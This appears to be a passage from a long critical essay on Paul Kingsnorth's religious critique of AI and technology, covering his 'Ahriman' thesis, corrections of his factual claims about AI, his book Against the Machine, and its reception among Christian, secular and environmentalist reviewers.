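The third question is "What if it's not a metaphor?" Klein had asked AI developers why they build something they think could end in calamity, and found that many felt a responsibility to "usher this new form of intelligence into the world". Kingsnorth asks who is being ushered in, and from where. Several readers had recommended Rudolf Steiner, the Austrian occultist who founded the anthroposophy movement. In a 1919 lecture, Steiner described three beings at work in history. Lucifer draws people away from matter,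 Ahriman draws them into it through cold calculation and technology, and Christ holds the two in balance. By Kingsnorth's account, Steiner expected Ahriman to take physical form at about the present time. In 1986, a computer scientist named David Black suggested that electricity would supply the substance of Ahriman's body and the computer its form.

Kingsnorth says he doesn't "buy Steiner's theology", but he keeps its central image. A page later he describes the internet as a nervous system, with a body forming in cobalt and silicon and a mind that people build by pouring their thoughts into it all day. He ends by asking how to live with this, and his answer is ascesis, or Christian self-discipline.

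### The factual claims

Kingsnorth took most of his facts from a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the tech industry. He repeats their claim that AI systems had no "theory of mind" in 2018 and that ChatGPT had reached the level of a seven-year-old by November 2022. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The claim matches research by the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, who tested language models with short stories. In one, a bag of popcorn was labelled "chocolate", and the model had to say what a character who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. Tomer Ullman at Harvard soon showed that small changes, such as making the bag transparent, led the model to give wrong answers. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that a later model, GPT-4, matched or beat human volunteers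 on most of a wider set of tests.

As Kingsnorth said, systems were quickly getting better at predicting what a character believes, but he was wrong to treat this ability as a key sign of consciousness, because a system can have it without experiencing anything.

Kingsnorth's claim that AIs trained to communicate in English had "secretly taught themselves" Persian is worse. It probably comes from test results in which models became able to answer questions in Persian once they reached a certain size. Nobody had trained them for that test, but their training data included Persian text from the web, so they hadn't learned the language in secret. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement.

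He also says that over half of those developing AI see at least a ten percent chance that it will lead to human extinction. The figure comes from a 2022 survey in which the research group AI Impacts questioned people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, not developers as such. Only about 160 of them answered the relevant question, which asked about extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. In a much larger survey in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a ten percent chance of outcomes that bad. Kingsnorth overstated the result, but the actual findings are still worrying.

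His claim that billions of people were using the new chatbots daily was a large overestimate, since OpenAI counted about 100 million weekly users that November.

### From religious language to a spirit

Even with every fact corrected, Kingsnorth would still have an argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Earlier tools extended the body, but digital technology extends consciousness.
2. It is developing abilities that its makers didn't plan and can't explain.
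3. Its makers talk as if they were bringing a new being into the world.
4. Every older culture believed in a realm of unseen beings, some of them hostile.
5. So one of these beings may be taking shape in the network.

McLuhan gives Kingsnorth less support than he needs. McLuhan wrote that *we* have extended *our* nervous system, but when Kingsnorth returns to the idea, it has become the nervous system "of some new consciousness". Kingsnorth makes a similar change to Klein's account of developers. In the first quotation they feel a duty to usher in a new form of intelligence, but a few paragraphs later he has them ushering in a new consciousness, still in quotation marks. He also emphasizes the verb "usher" and looks it up in a dictionary, but the verb is Klein's, from a summary of what many developers had told him.

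Unplanned abilities are a reason for worry. But engineers often fail to explain what a complicated system does, and that gap in their knowledge is no more evidence of a demon than of any other cause. The older cultures believed in spirits but disagreed about nearly everything else, including which ones were hostile.

Kingsnorth's remaining evidence is the way the builders talk. He quotes the transhumanists Martine Rothblatt and Elise Bohan, who say that people are making or building God, and Ray Kurzweil of Google, who answers the question of whether God exists with "Not yet". He also cites Kelly's remark that a mobile phone shows people more of God than a tree frog does. Kelly differs from the others because he is a practising Christian and was talking about the God he already believes in. The others do sound religious, but people who hoped to build a god would talk like this whether or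 not any spirit was involved, so their talk is evidence only of their motive.

In *Mechanical Theosis*, the Orthodox writer Robin Phillips takes the religion of Silicon Valley as seriously as Kingsnorth does, but only as a motive. He cites Anthony Levandowski, an engineer of self-driving cars who expected the world's connected computers to become something worth calling a god, and a friend of Harris's who found that people at the leading labs had "an emotional desire to meet and speak to" the most intelligent entity they had ever met. Phillips thinks such longings, along with money and competition, help explain why the labs keep racing despite the risks. But he says that computers run on minerals dug out of the ground and that "there is no ghost in the machine". He compares them to the idols in Isaiah, which were only wood and stone. His explanation accounts for everything Kingsnorth quotes,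 and it supports Kingsnorth's older claim that Progress is a substitute religion.

Casey Shutt, an Oklahoma pastor, takes Kingsnorth's side in the Mere Orthodoxy article. He points out that AI developers report nightmares and vertigo, while nobody suffers from "EV vertigo" over electric cars. But nobody expects electric cars to take over the world, and a danger can give people nightmares without a demon being behind it. Shutt also considers the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's view that AI is only a tool for combining what people have made, and replies that a spirit could still be using the tool. He admits that the question will probably not be settled until the end of time. If so, no discovery about AI can count for or against the claim that a spirit is behind it.

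Kingsnorth made a more modest argument to Plough. He said that Christians have to believe in beings who want to draw people away from God, and that such beings would use technology because it's the best way to get people's attention. Anyone who accepts the first claim may well accept the second, but the argument applies equally to television and cheap novels, and it doesn't show that the internet is a demon's body. He also mentioned that the first Apple computer went on sale for $666.66, while allowing that this might be a coincidence. The price was a coincidence. Steve Wozniak, who designed the machine, has said that he liked repeating digits and didn't know what the number meant.

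### How Orthodox is this?

Kingsnorth got the idea of a spirit taking a computer for its body from Steiner and Black. It is not ordinary Orthodox teaching, although belief in demons is. None of the main sources in *What Progress Wants* is Orthodox, and neither is McLuhan or Steiner. *The Neon God*, the second half of the internet essay, lists five religious critics of the Machine: Wendell Berry, Illich, Ellul, Philip Sherrard and McLuhan. Only Sherrard, an English theologian, belonged to the Orthodox Church.

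The same essay describes five days on Mount Athos, the Greek peninsula that Orthodox monks have governed for a thousand years. Kingsnorth nearly fell over when a monk pulled a smartphone from his robes. He had long felt that the sacred and the digital are "fatal to each other", and he concluded that few religious people share this belief. He also describes robot priests in Kyoto and Warsaw, and a magazine editor whose chatbot wrote a sermon and then added a prayer without being asked. "Funny how that keeps happening," he writes, though sermons often end with a prayer and chatbots learn from sermons. The monk's smartphone is a bigger problem for him, because he can't claim to speak for his own Church if its most conservative monks carry smartphones.

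Ascesis, by contrast, comes directly from the tradition. The word is Greek for exercise. The Desert Fathers, the early Christian hermits of Egypt, used fasting, poverty and solitude as training against temptation. In the Free Press essay, Kingsnorth proposes two ways of applying ascesis to technology. In the moderate version, people choose their limits and keep to them. He has no smartphone, turns his computer off at weekends, and refuses QR codes, satnavs, health passports and state digital currencies. In the radical version, people smash their phones with a hammer, sell their laptops, leave the internet for good and build a community with others who have done the same.

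Kingsnorth says that moderation won't be enough if users are helping to build their own replacement. Yet he uses technology in moderation himself, and he admits in an online essay that he is writing on the internet. This makes more sense if phones are addictive and intrusive than if they are parts of a demon. He gave Carman that simpler reason too, saying that with a smartphone he would be checking his email when he should be looking at his children. He suggested treating technology like any other passion, the Christian term for a desire that takes a person over.

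This is the soundest part of the essay, and it doesn't depend on Ahriman. It differs a little from the older practice. Orthodox Christians give up meat and dairy during Lent without thinking these foods are evil, and they eat them again at Easter. Kingsnorth's list mixes that kind of self-discipline with political refusals, such as avoiding a state currency, which need not make a person less greedy.

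### The cave saints

Two months before "The Universal", First Things published *A Wild Christianity*, an essay very different in tone. In it, Kingsnorth (2023) recalls spending the eve of his fiftieth birthday in a cave in the Burren, a region of limestone hills in the west of Ireland. St Colman Mac Duagh is said to have lived in the cave for seven years in the sixth century. Kingsnorth had slept there five years earlier, as a pagan. This time a storm made the roof leak so badly that he crawled out and went down to his tent, though he admits that Colman "would just have got wet".

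Early Irish monks, probably influenced by the Desert Fathers, went to caves, woods and islands to pray, and many stories about them involve animals. Colman had a cockerel to wake him, a mouse to nibble his ear if he stayed in bed, and a fly to mark his place in the Bible. St Kevin held out his hand so long in prayer that a blackbird nested in it and raised her chicks. Sea otters dried St Cuthbert's feet. Kingsnorth thinks the holiest hermits came so close to theosis, the Orthodox term for union with God, that they recovered the peace between people and animals in Eden. He knows these stories are legends. Gerald of Wales wrote down the one about the blackbird more than five centuries after Kevin died.

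In 2014 Kingsnorth went into a cave at Niaux and decided that the sacred was nature itself. Now he hears in streams and thunder a song "sung quietly through the land by its maker". He still loves nature, but as the work of that maker. Christians are supposed to renounce the world, and he reconciles this with his love of nature by saying that "the Earth and the world are not the same thing", so a hermit can leave the world of power and comfort by going further into the Earth.

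Kingsnorth is also less inclined here to blame a demon. He wants Christians to fight an inner war before a culture war, and he quotes Father Arseny, a Russian priest in a Soviet prison camp, who said that the Russian people had brought communism on themselves. "Who got us here? We did," Kingsnorth writes of the West. A Christian can consistently believe that demons tempt people and that people choose to give in, but the essay on AI is nearly all about the tempter.

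When Plough asked how a retreat to the caves could help the environmental movement, Kingsnorth said he didn't know that it could, and that technology had captured the movement anyway. He said the saints' communion with nature wasn't activism, "unless prayer is activism". His cave essay gives a harder answer in the story of Colman, who wrote to St Columba about his grief when his cockerel, mouse and fly died. Columba replied that Colman had been too rich when he had them, and told him, "Be rich no more." Kingsnorth admires the reply, but he doesn't say whether it also applies to people who mourn a forest.

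## Against the Machine and its critics, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 Kingsnorth asked Christians to fight an inner war before a culture war. In October 2024 he told an audience in New York that Christians who set out to defend the West are worshipping an idol. A year later he gathered his essays into a book, *Against the Machine*, and reviewers asked how much he had explained and how much of the book was Christian.

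### Against Christian civilisation

The New York talk was First Things' annual Erasmus Lecture. First Things announced in *The 2024 Erasmus Lecture* (2024) that Kingsnorth would attack the idea that religion is a useful "social glue" whether or not it is true.

Kingsnorth begins *Against Christian Civilization*, as published in First Things, with Charles Alexander Eastman (Ohiyesa), a Santee Dakota who was eighteen at the time of Custer's Last Stand. Eastman became a doctor, a Christian and a missionary to his own people. At one meeting, an old man listened to him and concluded that "this Jesus was an Indian", because Jesus opposed great possessions and was inclined to peace. After 35 years Eastman decided that Christianity and modern civilisation were irreconcilable.

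The lecture criticises what Kingsnorth calls civilisational religion, which values a faith for what it can do for a society. One of his examples is Ayaan Hirsi Ali, a former New Atheist who presented her conversion largely as a defence against authoritarian states, Islamism and "woke ideology". Another is the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who made a film telling the churches to offer young men a woman to find and a land to conquer. Kingsnorth points out that Peterson never mentions Christ.

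Kingsnorth finds support for Eastman in the Bible. When the Israelites ask for a king, the prophet Samuel warns them that a king would conscript their sons and tax their grain, but they choose one anyway. Christ tells people to give away their wealth, take no thought for tomorrow and not resist evil, and Kingsnorth argues that nobody could build a civilisation by following these teachings. He says modern economies depend on the deadly sins, since growth would collapse "in five minutes" without greed and envy. He therefore wants Christians to repent instead of defending the West. He explains the Greek word for repentance, *metanoia*, as a change in one's "way of seeing", a phrase he also uses to describe what is wrong with modern people.

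This argument works well against Peterson, since a religion isn't true just because it is useful to the West. Kingsnorth is a little hard on Hirsi Ali, who also wrote that she had found life without spiritual solace "unendurable".

But Kingsnorth's criticism extends beyond the modern West. A reply in First Things that December took him to be setting Jesus against Christian civilisation and "perhaps" against civilisation as such, though he had said "all civilization" without qualification. Here he overreaches. He claims, for instance, that civilisation has lengthened lives only to what hunter-gatherers already enjoyed. The anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan found in 2007 that hunter-gatherers who reached adulthood often lived to about seventy, but also that around two in five died before they were fifteen. His view is also hard to reconcile with the history of his own Church.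 Around 370 St Basil, one of its most revered saints, founded a great hospital and poorhouse outside Caesarea that needed a city's money, doctors and spare grain.

Kingsnorth still hopes for "a culture worth having". He thinks monks and hermits built the best of the old culture by accident, while looking for God. These views are consistent, but they put him in an awkward position as a cultural critic, because anyone who repents in order to get the culture back is making Peterson's mistake.

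### The book

*Against the Machine: On the Unmaking of Humanity* came out in September 2025. Kingsnorth opens it with a poem by Robinson Jeffers, whose work had been a model for Dark Mountain. The poem describes fishermen drawing in a purse seine, a net that closes like a drawstring bag, around fish that don't notice until it is tight.

*The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’*, in The New Atlantis, quotes Kingsnorth's current definition of the Machine as "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance". The tendency is a desire for control. In his account, it first became concrete in the labour gangs of ancient Egypt. It did so again on a much larger scale when the Enlightenment and the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions changed how Western people saw the world. This definition puts the source of the Machine inside human beings, where a Christian would also look for sin.

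Kingsnorth says healthy cultures rest on four Ps: people, place, prayer and the past. Jeffrey Bilbro, who reviewed the book for Mere Orthodoxy, noticed that Kingsnorth had listed only the first three in a 2023 talk. In his account, the Machine uproots all four and replaces them with four Ss. Modern people learn where they come from through science, who they are through the self, what to do through sex, and where they are going through the screen.

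Kingsnorth blames the left as much as big business. Gray's review, *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth* (2025), opens with a passage in which Kingsnorth compares the two to a pincer, with the left taking a culture apart and corporations "monetis[ing] the fragments". He doesn't side with the nationalist right either, and in a September 2025 interview he called the Christian nationalism at London marches "balls".

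Kingsnorth calls his own politics "reactionary radicalism", a term from the sociologist Craig Calhoun, who used it in *The Question of Class Struggle* to correct the Marxist historian E. P. Thompson. (The transcript of the same interview mistakenly has "John Calhoun".) Calhoun was describing people such as the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. They were reactionary because they resisted the factory system, which was about to destroy their trade and households, and radical because they wanted changes that would benefit them, not a return to a perfect past. Kingsnorth also applies the term to the Fen Tigers, who fought the draining of the English fens, West Papuans resisting loggers, and Mexico's Zapatistas. He thinks all of them were defending a "moral economy" of local trade and community ties.

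For readers who no longer have such a way of life to defend, Kingsnorth recommends ascesis, or spiritual self-discipline, as he did in his 2023 essay on AI, though he now calls its moderate practitioners "cooked" and its radical ones "raw".

### An intuition and a five-year test

In the chapter on AI, Kingsnorth writes that the new machines are a body "beginning to come to life". In *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, an UnHerd interview published the day the book came out, Sayers (2025) asked him whether he meant it. Kingsnorth stood by the words but was much less sure what they described. He didn't know whether the mind in that body was the Antichrist, a man, a demon or something people could make, and he doubted that people could make a mind at all. "It's an intuition," he said. "I'm not trying to prove anything." He suggested waiting five years to see whether AI turned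 out to be a bubble, and the fuss about nothing, or left people in "very uncharted territory".

Both of Kingsnorth's outcomes could happen. Investors in Britain's railways lost fortunes in the 1840s, and the country kept the railways.

Neither outcome would show whether there is a spirit in the network. A system that works by calculation alone could behave exactly like one with a demon in it, however capable both became. If the bubble burst, Kingsnorth could say that the spirit would try again, since he dates the Machine back to the pharaohs. His test can show whether he was right to take AI seriously, but he would need another way to find out what AI is.

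Touchstone returned to the subject in its November/December 2026 issue, reprinting a Substack essay by Kingsnorth under the subtitle "On Refusing the Temptation to Make & Be Gods". He begins with Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction novelist, who predicted in 1993 that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones. One of several ways Vinge thought this might happen was that large computer networks and their users might "wake up" together as a superhuman being. This closely resembles Kingsnorth's picture of a mind forming in the internet, though Vinge did not invoke demons.

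Sayers also asked about a line in the book, "bombing the data centres, this is the mindset of the raw ascetic." Kingsnorth said that destroying data centres would be a good idea if they were developing superhuman AI, but that people would build more unless their way of seeing had changed. He believes in non-violent direct action, which for him can include wrecking a technology as long as nobody gets hurt, though bombing a building where people work seems unlikely to meet that condition.

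Kingsnorth partly misrepresents Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. According to Kingsnorth, Yudkowsky wants to bomb the data centres of any country that develops AI and destroy its electricity network, which makes him "a kind of Silicon Valley Ted Kaczynski". In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide agreement to shut down the large computing clusters that train AI. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that hadn't signed, but he didn't propose attacking electricity networks. His proposal is drastic, but it relies on states to enforce a ban, whereas Kaczynski acted alone.

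### Is the Machine too broad?

Charles Carman, reviewing the book in The New Atlantis, shares many of Kingsnorth's fears but finds some of his grand claims "too vague to call either correct or incorrect". He asks who doesn't have a drive for control, if that is the sign of the Machine. Crisis Magazine similarly complains that the Machine is almost indistinguishable from modernity. Repp's 2026 review for Philosophy Now, *Against the Machine by Paul Kingsnorth*, lists contradictions that Kingsnorth doesn't seem to notice: he attacks cars but adores his VW camper van, and he gives the Machine modern origins but then finds it in ancient Egypt.

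Kingsnorth's definition accounts for Egypt, because a tendency can be ancient even if the system it has built is new. But this raises a problem for the four Ps, because the Egyptians had all of them and still built the first Machine.

Kingsnorth also answers that he isn't always trying to prove things. He writes, "I'll tell you a story," instead of arguing that the internet has been a disaster. Bilbro defends this approach in Mere Orthodoxy. He admits that the history and philosophy are sometimes imprecise or too simple, but says Kingsnorth is after something deeper, which people reach through story and ritual.

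That's a fair defence of the stories, but Kingsnorth also makes ordinary historical claims that readers can check. He says the left helps capitalism to destroy customary ways of life. Yet his own examples of reactionary radicals include the Zapatistas and, as Repp notes, Brazil's landless workers' movement, both of which are on the left. Perhaps he means only the cultural left of rich countries, which would be a narrower claim and easier to defend.

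The breadth of the idea also makes it hard to apply. The Ecological Citizen's *Opposing the machine* (2026), a response from an environmentalist who welcomes much of the book, asks whether Kingsnorth's condemnation covers antibiotics and anaesthesia, and if so when he plans to give them up. Kingsnorth told Sayers that modernity makes plenty of good and useful things, and that his question is what is lost in exchange. He needs a way to judge which losses are worth accepting. The Luddites had a test that could be applied to one machine at a time. A letter of 1812 in Ned Ludd's name demanded a law against "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality". Kingsnorth says he admires the Luddites for rejecting only "certain types of technology", and his book would be more practical if he had followed their example.

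Repp thinks the lack of a clear alternative is the book's most serious flaw, since Kingsnorth never says when or where his moral economy existed. Kingsnorth refuses on principle to supply a plan. When an imaginary reader asks how to resist, he answers, "I can't answer the question. I don't know you." That makes sense for someone who distrusts universal schemes. But Repp's question is about the past, and a chapter on how one weaving village fed itself, and who was poor in it, would have helped answer it.

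### Reason and rationalism

Carman also objects to Kingsnorth's treatment of reason. Kingsnorth lists reason among the features of the Machine's gaze, and advises readers to be "reasonable rather than rational" without explaining the difference. He relies on Iain McGilchrist, a psychiatrist who argues that the brain's left hemisphere, which analyses and manipulates parts, has taken over from the right, which sees the whole. But McGilchrist also credits the left hemisphere's gifts with "nothing less than civilisation itself", and warns against people who would abandon clarity and precision. Carman wishes Kingsnorth had admitted this disagreement.

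McGilchrist doesn't seem troubled by it. He calls the book "simply brilliant" under *What People Say* on Kingsnorth's website, though blurbs are rarely critical. In the UnHerd interview, Kingsnorth put the point more carefully than he does in the book. He said that the left hemisphere is supposed to serve the right, and that modern people have become very good at seeing parts and may have lost something more important. On that view, reason is a good servant, and rationalism is the mistake of putting it in charge.

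Kingsnorth comes close to this in the book when he writes that the moral economy "rarely makes rational sense. But it makes human sense". By "rational" he seems to mean efficient, or profitable on paper. A farmer who keeps an unprofitable field because his grandfather cleared it isn't being stupid. If Kingsnorth had explained that he was using "rational" in this sense, he could have criticised narrow calculation without appearing to reject science, which he needs for his evidence about dioxins and plastic in the sea.

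### How Christian is it?

Crisis Magazine's reviewer asks whether Kingsnorth objects to the Machine because it separates people from Christ or just because it is the Machine. The reviewer infers the first but says Kingsnorth never develops it. Kingsnorth puts far more energy into criticizing waste, such as the fifty million tonnes of electronic rubbish thrown out each year. To the reviewer, he sounds like a secular environmentalist and a romantic. The reviewer also objects that he tells Christians to copy the hill peoples of Southeast Asia when they should be reviving the Christian culture they already have.

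Kingsnorth answers much of this in the lecture, where he argues from Christ's commands and quotes a passage from the Letter of James telling the rich to weep over their corroding gold and the wages they have withheld. A Christian who has read James has good reason to mind when rich countries ship their rubbish to poor ones. Kingsnorth also thinks Christians should resist the temptation to revive Christian culture.

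The four Ps are harder to defend. In the lecture Kingsnorth calls prayer "the heart of the matter", but in the book it is one of four supports for a healthy culture, and it can belong to any religious tradition. Someone without religious belief could adopt all four in order to hold a society together, which is the civilisational religion he attacked in New York. He may have been trying to reach secular readers. If so, he had to describe religion from the outside, as something cultures need, as Peterson does.

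A critic in The Ecological Citizen objects from the opposite side, arguing that the book has too much God in it and too little nature, and that Kingsnorth took "a wrong turn" in turning to transcendence. In the critic's view, the world "doesn't need God to enchant it", because spirit is already present in living bodies and places. Materialists drain the life out of matter, on this account, and believers in a heaven complete the loss by moving everything sacred elsewhere. The critic also calls it unhelpful to think of AI as the Antichrist, and objects to how Christian societies have treated women and Jews.

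Kingsnorth can answer part of this criticism. The critic accuses him of "disembodied spirituality", but the Orthodox God is present in creation through His energies, and Kingsnorth's favourite saints live with otters and blackbirds. He also made clear in New York that he does not want to defend Christian societies. He has no good reply to the charge that his emphasis has moved from the environment to humanity. He still blames technology for "the coming climate apocalypse", according to the headline of Gray's review in the New Statesman, but the subtitle of the book mentions only humanity. The Machine is destroying the Earth, according to Kingsnorth's website, but the site also includes the warning that "our very soul is now at stake".

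### Gloom

In *Against Doom*, published in The Metropolitan Review, the Catholic writer Emma Collins calls *Against the Machine* the most depressing book she has ever read and says she had to put it down for days at a time. She argues that Christianity is a religion of hope and that, according to St Paul, prophets speak to strengthen, encourage and comfort people, while Kingsnorth tells them that "something is coming" and to "buckle up". She reads the line about data centres as an invocation of violence and says that after it she can't take anything he says about God seriously.

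The Hebrew prophets often offered no comfort. In his lecture Kingsnorth cites Habakkuk, who complains to God about injustice and learns that God is sending the Chaldeans to invade. Kingsnorth also claims to be hopeful. He told Sayers that "for a Christian, the coming of the Antichrist is all good", because everything gets sorted out afterwards, and that a collapsing culture leaves people free to start again. Near the end of the book he asks readers to "prepare the seedbed" for a culture that may grow long after they are dead.

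There is some hope, but Collins is right that there isn't much, and "all good" is rather casual about the people who would have to live through the collapse. More sympathetic readers also had trouble with the tone. Brad East, a theologian who reviewed the book for Commonweal, was "prepared to adore" it, but found that chapters which worked as separate newsletters became preachy and tedious when he read all 27 together.

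Collins also makes a more important objection, which is theological. She cites Pope Leo, who said that inventing new technology can be a way of sharing in God's work as creator. In the lecture, Kingsnorth lists metalwork among the results of the Fall. But in Exodus, God fills a craftsman named Bezalel with His spirit so that he can work in gold, silver and bronze. Kingsnorth could answer that Bezalel was furnishing a place of worship and Silicon Valley is not. That would be a good answer, but he would be conceding that the purpose of a technology matters and that making things isn't in itself a rebellion.

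### A mystic who changed sides?

Several reviewers think the conversion changed less than it seems to. Stephen McAlpine, an Australian Protestant who reviewed the book for the theological journal Themelios, writes that conversion didn't take Kingsnorth from materialism to mysticism, because he was "already there when he was converted". McAlpine thinks all he has done is "switch allegiances". Bilbro says the direction of Kingsnorth's thinking had been apparent since Dark Mountain. East remembers filling the margins of *Confessions of a Recovering Environmentalist* with impatient notes to a man who desired God but wouldn't take the decisive step, and thinking, "Just do it already."

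East's notes are the best evidence of the three, since he says he made them before he knew of Kingsnorth's conversion. They show that a Christian reader could see a religious hunger in the essays, but not that it was a hunger for Christianity in particular, and Kingsnorth turned to Zen and then to a coven first. Carman, in The New Atlantis, gives more weight to events around 2021. He treats the pandemic and the conversion together as background to the book, and says Kingsnorth learned from them that the Machine was as much a spiritual threat as a physical one.

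McAlpine is right that Kingsnorth believed in unseen powers before he believed in Christ, but "all he has done" is an odd way for a Christian to describe a change of allegiance. As a pagan, Kingsnorth chose his own rituals and looked for the sacred in the woods. In the New York lecture, he describes Christ's commands as orders and admits, "How I hate them."

The three reviewers who saw continuity are all Christians, and they naturally read his earlier books as leading to the faith they already held. The critic in The Ecological Citizen believes roughly what Kingsnorth believed when he came out of the cave at Niaux in 2014, that the sacred is in the living world and nowhere else, and so sees him as having abandoned the right view.
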